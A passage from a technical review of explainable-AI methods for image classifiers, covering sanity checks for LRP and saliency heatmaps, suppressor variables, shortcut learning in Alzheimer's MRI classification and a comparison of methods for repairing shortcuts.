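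*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to an audit because its participants marked concepts that a classifier should not use. They knew that shortcuts existed, but not which ones the classifier had learned. The instructions described a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and the researchers added some suspicious concepts to one of the lists. This is probably a realistic amount of help for a trained auditor, but not for an ordinary user.

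Without such a direct request, people may see an irrelevant feature and not object to it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five other photographs served as the explanation. If all five shared a feature with the original, this meant that the AI had used the feature. If the feature varied, the AI had ignored it. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100:

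| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so an AI that relied on it should have received lower ratings. An instruction video had even warned that explanations that were too similar could mean the AI would fail on other images, but the ratings were not lower. Only 5 of the 59 participants gave clearly higher ratings when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same and 40 showed little difference. When the distance varied, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

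*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports a related problem from an earlier experiment with 33 people. Some explanations showed people doing various things on the tracks, which suggested that the AI had learned the general idea of being on the tracks. Participants rated these explanations no higher than ones that consistently showed the wrong action.

Reference examples in CRP require the same kind of inference, because the reader has to notice what the images share and decide whether the classifier should use it. Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies made this easy with artefacts that stand out on their own, such as a watermark. A black border is also easy to notice without comparing several images. Müller and Klausing's participants were novices who rated the AI's overall performance, and some may have ignored the background because it had nothing to do with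 danger. Asking them directly whether the AI had used the background might have produced better answers.

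## Randomised networks and known answers: whether the scores describe the model

In the border study, some LRP heatmaps marked the border even for the network that did not use it, so not every wrong answer was the reader's fault. The relevance scores themselves may misrepresent the network. Researchers have checked this by randomising networks' weights to see whether the heatmaps change, and by building tasks for which they know the correct heatmap in advance.

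### Randomising a network from the top

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of a trained network's final layer with random values, then continued layer by layer towards the input. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that stays the same while the network loses what it has learned cannot explain what it learned. In a second test, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

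Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which uses no network but still produces pictures that look like plausible explanations.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test LRP, but it did test gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network. The result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the relevance scores. With the signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Without them, the heatmaps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

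The outline remains because each pixel's relevance is its input value multiplied by its gradient. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 5, 5). A gradient of (2, 1, −1, 3) gives relevances of (0, 0, −5, 15), and a random gradient of (−1, 4, 2, −2) gives (0, 0, 10, −10). The signs and sizes change, but the zeros stay in the same places. A person who looks only at which pixels have nonzero relevance could mistake the second map for a sensible explanation.

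### Why the positive-only rule forgets the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested LRP directly in *When Explanations Lie*. They also ran a simpler check, without randomising the network, by explaining two different classes for the same image. With the positive-only rule in VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute pixel differences (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

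They repeated the check on 200 images, using structural similarity (SSIM) to compare the correct class with a random one. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. The positive-only rule and several related methods scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The reason becomes clear if we write the rule as a matrix. For one layer,

R(lower) = Z · R(upper), with Zᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺

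Column j of Z lists the shares of its relevance that neuron j passes to each of its inputs. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Passing relevance through n layers means multiplying n such matrices:

R(pixels) = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ · R(output)

Each column of a product AB is a weighted average of the columns of A, with weights from a column of B. Averages lie between the things they average, so the columns of AB are never further apart than those of A and are usually closer together, and each extra layer averages them again.

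With 2 × 2 matrices we can calculate how fast this happens. If the columns are (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), the gap between them is p − q. That is also the determinant of the matrix, since p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the gaps multiply. Suppose every layer has this matrix, whose gap is 0.4:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
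| To input 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| To input 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let neuron 1 stand for "cat" and neuron 2 for "spaniel", and start with a relevance of 1 at one or the other:

| Layers | Heatmap for "cat" | Heatmap for "spaniel" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) | 0.064 |
| 10 | (0.6667, 0.3333) | (0.6666, 0.3334) | 0.0001 |

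After one layer the two classes point to different inputs. After ten, no viewer could tell the heatmaps apart.

Once all the columns equal the same vector c, the product has rank one and turns any relevance from above into c multiplied by the total relevance. By conservation, that total is the class score, so the heatmap is f(x) · c. The upper layers, which distinguish "cat" from "spaniel", affect only the heatmap's overall brightness, and the usual rescaling for display removes this effect. The pattern c still depends on the image and the lower layers, so the heatmap can follow real features of the animal and look convincing.

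For larger matrices, Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under mild conditions. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are the edges of a cone, and each multiplication produces a narrower cone inside it. One of the conditions excludes orthogonal columns, which for non-negative columns means that two neurons share no inputs. The 2 × 2 identity matrix has such columns, and its gap stays at 1 however many times it is multiplied by itself.

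This exception matters in convolutional networks, where neurons at distant positions share no inputs until the relevance has spread through many layers. Convergence therefore happens within small regions first. The upper layers can still make one region brighter than another, but they no longer determine the details inside each region.

### Which rules escape

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues placed two random sets of relevance values at an upper layer, passed both down, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. A value of 1 means the two results are proportional, so the starting relevance no longer affects the pattern. They used 1,000 pairs of backward passes for each method.

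| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Converged |
| Positive-only rule | Converged fastest; median above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Converged to at least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable convergence in ResNet-50, weaker in VGG-16 |
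| Composite of basic and alpha-beta rules | Local convergence in VGG-16, global in ResNet-50 |

The basic rule avoids this because its matrices contain negative entries. Their columns also add up to 1 if there are no biases, but multiplying by them no longer takes averages. With columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the gap between the classes is 2 after one layer and 8 after three. The drawback is that the relevances grow too, to 4.5 and −3.5 for a starting relevance of 1, and this growth resembles the noise in gradient-based heatmaps.

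DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the method converged, which is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's heatmaps change when the weights are randomised.

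However, negative entries are not enough to prevent convergence, since the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has them and still converged. Stronger negative evidence slowed the convergence in VGG-16, but the heatmaps became rather noisy.

Composites are a partial remedy. In VGG-16, randomising the fully connected layers changes their heatmaps, but convergence begins in the convolutional layers below. Composites help less in ResNet-50 because an averaging step just before the output gives every position the same relevance vector. The last convolutional layers also have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix the whole image.

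Another remedy is to compare the heatmaps of different classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete for each pixel and sets to zero the pixels that the chosen class loses, which lets LRP heatmaps pass the 2018 tests. Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive LRP leaves the convergence in place. If two heatmaps are nearly proportional, subtracting one from the other leaves only their small differences, which may not fully describe the evidence for either class.

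### The dispute over randomisation scores

Researchers who had developed LRP replied to the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They began by showing that two kinds of test disagreed. In one, they replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with blurred ones, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the other, the randomisation test, had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

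One explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM compares two heatmaps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance near 0, so they score as almost completely different. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

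Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the upper layers should not completely change a faithful heatmap. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers cannot use it, so its relevance should stay near zero. When the researchers kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, LRP still marked faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and left the lake and grass blank.

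Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, but one group's activations are ten times as large, and random weights connect both groups to the next layer. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution equals or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. This follows from a theorem that the ratio of the two contributions has a Cauchy distribution. The figure rises as the weak group grows, reaching 25% when it has a hundred times as many neurons as the strong group.

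Skip connections preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. The relevance that passed through the layer's weights changed, but the larger part that passed through the skip connection did not, so an accurate heatmap would not have changed completely.

These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to the network's weights and recommend using the test only to check whether it responds at all. But their reply does not answer the objections to the positive-only rule, because the "cat" and "spaniel" heatmaps came from one intact network and the proof of convergence involves no randomisation. Features that both classes share would make their heatmaps overlap, but heatmaps from other methods differed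 clearly between classes.

### Revised tests and averaged heatmaps

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced a smooth version of the test. It averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, to reduce the effect of noise, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient-based methods score worse and hardly affected the positive-only rule. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16, so noise explains some of the original ranking but not most of it.

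The efficient version sorts a heatmap's relevance values into bins and calculates their entropy, instead of comparing pictures. The entropy is high when the values are spread over many bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients on this version, the reverse of the 2018 result.

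No method was consistently best, and all of them scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a random heatmap ranked slightly above LRP with the epsilon rule. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original and revised versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the revised ones usually scored higher.

Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no check. This is only weak evidence against convergence, because randomising the whole network also changes the lower layers, and a heatmap that depends only on those layers will change with them. To test whether a heatmap reflects the final decision, one has to alter the upper layers alone or compute the heatmap for a different class.

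Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer another reason for LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. They study heatmaps averaged over m altered copies of an image, where "convergence" means that the average settles down as m grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both LRP and gradients, but the constants differ. If relevance can vary over a range r, then the number of copies that keeps the error below t with probability 1 − δ is

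m = r² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With the positive-only rule and a starting relevance of 1, each input's relevance lies between 0 and 1, so the range r is 1. Keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% probability then takes 185 copies, whatever the network's weights. For gradients, the range grows with the size of the weights in every layer.

For the alpha-beta rule, the range is also independent of the weights, but it grows so fast with depth that the guarantee has little practical use. With α = 2 and β = 1 in a network of 16 layers, r is about 3.2 billion. In experiments, the averages varied much less than the guarantee allows. For ResNet-50 and 100 noisy copies, after rescaling, two separate averages of squared gradients differed 3.1 times as much as two averages from the positive-only rule and 1.3 times as much as two from the alpha-beta rule.

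LRP's independence from the size of the weights only partly explains why its heatmaps change so little when the weights are randomised. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves the shares in Z unchanged, but drawing new weights at random changes them. Even those changes may not reach the pixels, because of the tendency towards rank one. This tendency would also make averaged heatmaps settle quickly, so their stability is not evidence that they are faithful.

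### Relevance at a hidden layer

CRP, DRSA and PCX all use relevance at a hidden layer, which has passed through fewer matrices than relevance at the pixels. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, relevance has passed through only the three fully connected layers, where the usual composite applies the basic or epsilon rule instead of the positive-only rule, so convergence cannot distort the ranking of channels there. At the tenth convolutional layer, where CRP found the channels for the watermark on the safe, relevance has passed through three more layers. If each of these had the gap of 0.4 from the worked example, 6.4% of the original difference would remain, compared with 0.0007% after all thirteen convolutional layers.

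The conditional heatmap for a channel is more susceptible to this problem, because its relevance still has to pass down to the pixels. Two channels that are relevant at the same position tend to produce similar fine detail below it, even if one responds to texture and the other to shape. The heatmap still shows roughly where the channel was relevant, but an auditor who wants to know what the channel detected should rely more on reference examples and on experiments that silence the channel.

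Convergence may also be partly why the composite sorted related animals into groups less accurately than the epsilon rule in the PCX tests. The accuracy figures were averages over layers, and the positive-only rule would have blurred the differences between classes more in the lower layers.

### Tasks with a known answer

Randomising a network's weights tests whether a heatmap depends on them, but not whether it marks the right pixels. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks in which the right pixels are known. They were also responding to the 2018 results, which they thought might be due to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network's heatmap may outline it. Similar heatmaps before and after randomisation would then be weak evidence about the method.

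In one task, a digit appeared with a rectangle, a circle or no extra shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. In another task, two photographs appeared side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the correct object, and both gave different results for a random network.

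Guided backpropagation thus passed a test it had failed on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld did not include LRP, and their comparison has the same limit as the efficient randomisation test. The networks for digits and shapes may differ in their lower layers too, so a method could mark the right object without responding to the upper layers. Applying the method to a single network's outputs for both objects would be a harder test.

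Two larger benchmarks use computer-generated images. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, consists of questions about scenes of simple objects, and each question determines which objects should receive relevance. This assumes that a network that answers correctly used those objects. If it used a shortcut instead, an accurate heatmap would get a low score. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, takes its reference from the network's own behaviour. Its images show artificial birds made of separate parts, so researchers can delete a part and run the network again to measure how much the network depends on it.

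Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, derived reference explanations from the equations of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables. Their network forecasts this system and explains 99.99% of the variance in test data. They used the equations to calculate how much each variable should affect the forecast, then multiplied these effects by the variables' current values to get a reference for gradient times input and LRP.

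Scores from the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. The correlation for the positive-only rule was 0.68, even though that rule was applied in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the rest. Negative influences are as real as positive ones in this system, so discarding them removes part of the answer.

The match with the equations was also better in the unstable region, where the forecasts were less accurate, than in the stable regions, where they were more accurate. Higgs and colleagues suggest that when errors grow slowly, many incorrect sets of influences can still produce a good forecast. A mismatch in the stable regions may therefore mean that the network learned the wrong dynamics and the explanation accurately reflected them. Comparing explanations with a system's true dynamics tests the explanation method only if the network has learned those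 dynamics.

### Suppressor variables

The network and the world can also differ when the network is perfect. Suppose a classifier judges a mole by its brightness, but the lamp varies from one photograph to the next. Let the brightness of the mole be x₁ = label + noise, where the noise comes from the lamp, and let the brightness of the surrounding skin be x₂ = noise. The model

f = x₁ − x₂

recovers the label exactly. With label 1 and noise 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, the score is 1, and the relevances are (4, −3).

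The skin input, x₂, has a relevance of −3, although on its own it carries no information about the label. Such an input is called a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. The relevance describes the model correctly, since setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score from 1 to 4. However, a reader who takes it as a description of the data could wrongly conclude that bright skin is a sign against the condition.

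If the label is still 1 but the noise is −2, the inputs are −1 and −2 and the relevances are (−1, 2). The mole now seems to count against the correct answer and the skin in favour of it. Over many images with a label of 1 and noise that averages zero, the mean relevances are (1, 0), which reflect the data. Averages of absolute relevance would not. Clustering the heatmaps could also separate bright photographs from dark ones and make them look like two strategies.

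Sixt and colleagues mention earlier work by Kindermans and others, who showed that LRP gives incorrect explanations of linear models when the input contains noise. "Incorrect" here means that the explanation fails to isolate the signal in the data. The same researchers proposed PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal from the covariance of the inputs:

a = Cov(x)w / (wᵀCov(x)w)

The relevance of input i is then wᵢaᵢ times the score. In the example, w is (1, −1). If the label has variance 1 and the noise has variance s² and is independent of the label, then

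Cov(x)w = (1 + s² − s², s² − s²) = (1, 0)

The denominator is 1, so the relevances are (1, 0) for the photograph with label 1. The skin gets zero relevance, which is right about the data but hides the model's dependence on the skin. Sixt and colleagues found a further problem with PatternAttribution in deep networks, where it converges like the positive-only rule.

Unlike a shortcut, a suppressor does not correlate with the label. A heatmap can mark both equally strongly, and editing the image does not distinguish them, since the score depends on both. An auditor who finds relevance on the background can check whether the background alone predicts the label in the data. If it does not, the classifier may be using the background to correct for lighting, and removing it could make the predictions worse.

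### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the score for a baseline input. It is linear if, roughly, its explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

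Two functions of a single input illustrate the problem:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 0.5)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with 0 as the baseline, a complete method has to assign x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, whose slope there is −2. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

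LRP has several rules, and whether the theorem applies depends on which one is used. For g, the basic rule gives x a relevance of −2, the same as gradient times input. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it is incomplete, since the bias of −0.5 receives the other 3 units of the score. An implementation that returned the bias's share to x to enforce conservation would give 1 again and lose the information about the slope. The positive-only rule also gives 1, but it isn't linear, which is why, in an earlier example, it could give relevance to an input that had no influence.

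The theorem therefore does not cover every LRP rule, but falling outside its assumptions does not make a rule more informative. Adebayo and colleagues note that people can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it repeatedly on altered inputs to find out.

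## Brain scans and rare subgroups: from finding a shortcut to repairing it

Software that prepares brain scans for a classifier often removes the skull first, a step called skull-stripping. Networks that detect Alzheimer's disease tend to be more accurate on stripped scans. To find out why, researchers at the Medical University of Graz trained the same network on eight versions of the same scans. Their study, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, compares the networks' accuracy and LRP heatmaps.

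### Eight versions of the same scans

The researchers took 990 MRI scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people without it from ADNI, a research database. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of men and women. The researchers put all of a person's scans in the same set (training, validation or test), so a network couldn't gain accuracy by recognising individuals.

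Four versions of the scans kept the skull and four removed it. In each set, one version kept the original grey levels. The other three made every voxel (a 3D pixel) black or white, with thresholds at 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. These black-and-white versions preserve shapes but lose the contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, a scan without the skull is little more than a silhouette of the brain.

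The researchers trained each version up to 30 times, with different splits of the data and different initial weights. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from studies in Austria. The table gives the average AUCs:

| Version | With skull, ADNI | With skull, Austria | Stripped, ADNI | Stripped, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
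| Black and white, 27.5% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Removing the grey levels from stripped ADNI scans lowered the AUC by at most 0.04, so shape alone is enough for nearly the same performance. Stripping also creates a sharp edge between the brain and the empty background, and the average heatmaps were strongest along this edge. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on the brain's volume and outline rather than changes within the tissue.

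Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a marker. But the outline of a stripped scan also depends on where the software drew the boundary, and the Austrian results suggest that its placement matters. With the original grey levels, stripping improved the AUC by 0.11 on ADNI scans but by only 0.01 on the Austrian ones.

The researchers found that the amount of tissue in the scans was similar in both collections before skull stripping but differed systematically afterwards, which may have caused the losses. It can't explain all of them, because two of the black-and-white versions with the skull also fell to almost chance level. The Austrian patients and controls also came from two separate studies, which may have affected the results.

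### How much LRP and SpRAy added

A network trained on silhouettes has to use shape, but one trained on ordinary stripped scans might use something else, so the researchers compared their heatmaps. The heatmaps for ordinary stripped scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the black-and-white stripped versions, but only 0.08 to 0.23 with those for the versions that kept the skull.

Some of this similarity probably comes from the method. The study used LRP's positive-only rule, which gives no relevance to an input of zero. If the background of a stripped scan is zero, the heatmaps for all the stripped versions are confined to the brain, which alone makes them overlap. When every layer uses this rule, the heatmap also contains little information about the upper layers, so the edge may stand out partly because the lower layers respond to any sharp contrast.

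SpRAy, which clusters similar heatmaps, did not isolate the outline as a strategy. Every stripped scan has an outline, so relying on it can't separate the scans into groups. Only one of the three networks the researchers examined most closely had heatmap clusters that matched the diagnosis. That network was trained on scans with the skull at the 41.25% threshold, and one of its clusters had unexpected relevance on the skull. SpRAy also split the healthy people whom the main network had classified as patients into two groups, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and one with more relevance around the fluid-filled ventricles.

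### A test with eight examples

The Graz researchers did not try to repair their networks. Most repair methods need images in which the shortcut and the label don't go together, and these may be rare in medicine. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under such conditions in April 2026, using ResNet-18 networks and five datasets:

| Dataset | What the network should detect | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
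| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue images | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 1,000 images in total for training and validation. In the symmetric version of Smiling, for instance, 98% of the smiling people have a bold watermark and 98% of the others have a faint one. In the asymmetric versions, the two values of the shortcut are split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. The two classes and two shortcut values give four groups, the smallest of which have eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has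 1,507 images and a less extreme, natural correlation.

The main measure is the average of the accuracies in the four groups. For every dataset except Follicles, the test set has many more images from the rare groups. In a symmetric dataset, a network that relied entirely on the shortcut would be right for 98% of ordinary images, but its accuracies in the four groups would be 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, an average of 50%. The unrepaired network for symmetric Squares came close to this, with 97.5% accuracy on the validation set and a group average of 51.1% on the test set.

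### Five repair methods

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network but gives more weight to groups with large errors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right features and that the last layer weights them badly.

P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced, removes the shortcut from a hidden layer's activations. It needs a direction v that represents the shortcut. One way to find v is to take images of a single class, subtract the average activations of those without the shortcut from the average of those with it, and scale the result to length 1. Restricting this to one class keeps differences between the classes out of v. The method then replaces every activation vector a with

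a′ = a − v(vᵀa − vᵀz)

where z is the average for images without the shortcut. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (5, 5) and vᵀz = 2. Then vᵀa = 7, and the new activations are (5, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). Every image now has the value 2 along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. But if the first neuron detected something useful, the repair has also reduced its activation from 5 to 2. P-ClArC therefore works best when the shortcut's direction is perpendicular to those of the useful features.

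RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to the shortcut:

loss = classification loss + λ(gᵀv)²

Here g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the same v, a gradient of (2, 1) gives a penalty of 4λ, while a gradient of (4, −3) gives none, because moving along v would not change the score. Unlike P-ClArC, which changes the activations for every class, the penalty can apply to selected classes only. It could therefore preserve the use of the puma's whiskers, which pruning a watermark channel would affect.

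Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing examples. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher checks the result. If the watermark has become bolder but the person is still not smiling, CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling". The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in this study it was a network trained on balanced data.

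### Accuracy after repair

All the methods except CFKD need to know which group an image belongs to. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true groups and once with groups found by SpRAy. The table gives average group accuracies in percent, with the results for SpRAy's labels after the slash where it produced usable ones:

| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
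| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
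| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. Group DRO and P-ClArC had smaller gains but improved the average every time, with both true labels and SpRAy's labels. RR-ClArC often did well with true labels but was unreliable with SpRAy's. On Follicles, it left the network worse than before the repair.

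Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, but the comparison somewhat favours the explanation-based methods. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on new images, but here it reused training images, only 32 of them for most datasets. The networks had usually learned these images perfectly, so there was almost no error left to correct. Group DRO started from a network that already relied on the shortcut, though people normally use it from the beginning of training. Only CFKD had a teacher trained on balanced data. Its results show what the method could achieve with a very good teacher, and a human expert may be less consistent.

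A good average can also hide a group for which the repair failed. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but worst-group accuracy was 45.9%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images and couldn't find the cause. They found the images plausible, but judging them properly requires expert knowledge of tissue.

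### SpRAy as a labelling tool

SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. Its labels were almost perfect for Squares, where the background brightness affects most of the image. In symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. For Blond, it didn't find the gender groups in either version.

These failures are partly due to the small size of the groups. Eight or ten faces may have too little in common to form a cluster, especially when the shortcut is as complex as gender. The watermark's opacity also varied continuously, which makes a clear gap between clusters less likely.

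In other cases SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the expected shortcut. In symmetric Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all from one class. In Blond, it often sorted people by background colour. The networks may have used these features, so SpRAy could help discover shortcuts even where it fails to label the expected one. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds and did not test this.

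Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups. Delzer and Bender drew two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps and outlined clusters by hand. The most important setting was the layer from which they took the relevance. A middle layer worked best for Squares, and layers near the output worked best elsewhere. How clear the heatmaps looked did not reliably predict how well they clustered. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

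### Choosing a repair on two images

Each method has settings, and developers usually keep the version that does best on the validation set. If they measure ordinary accuracy, they can end up choosing a network that relies on the shortcut. In a symmetric dataset, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 98%, which beats one that ignores the shortcut and is right 95% of the time in every group.

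Delzer and Bender therefore used the average group accuracy on the validation set for every method except CFKD. This is fairer but extremely noisy, because the two rare groups in a symmetric dataset have only four validation images between them. A network that is right half the time in these groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If 100 settings each produce a network like this, with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get all four right. A network that is right 90% of the time would miss at least one in about a third of cases, so it could easily score lower than a worse one.

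The results for P-ClArC show how misleading such scores can be. On asymmetric Blond, the validation score was highest when P-ClArC changed the activations in the first layer, but the test score was highest when it changed those in the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6% on the test set, but calculating the direction v another way, with the other settings unchanged, would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings to try, so there are fewer chances to pick a version that did well on validation by luck.

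Wrong labels make it even harder to choose a version. With SpRAy's labels for symmetric Smiling, the chosen version of RR-ClArC scored 57.0% on the test set. Another of the 20 versions with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the version chosen with true labels, which scored 68.7%. So training with imperfect labels could still produce a good repair, but the mislabelled validation images led to a bad choice. An auditor with time to label only some images by hand should probably start with the validation set.

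### From a heatmap to a justified finding

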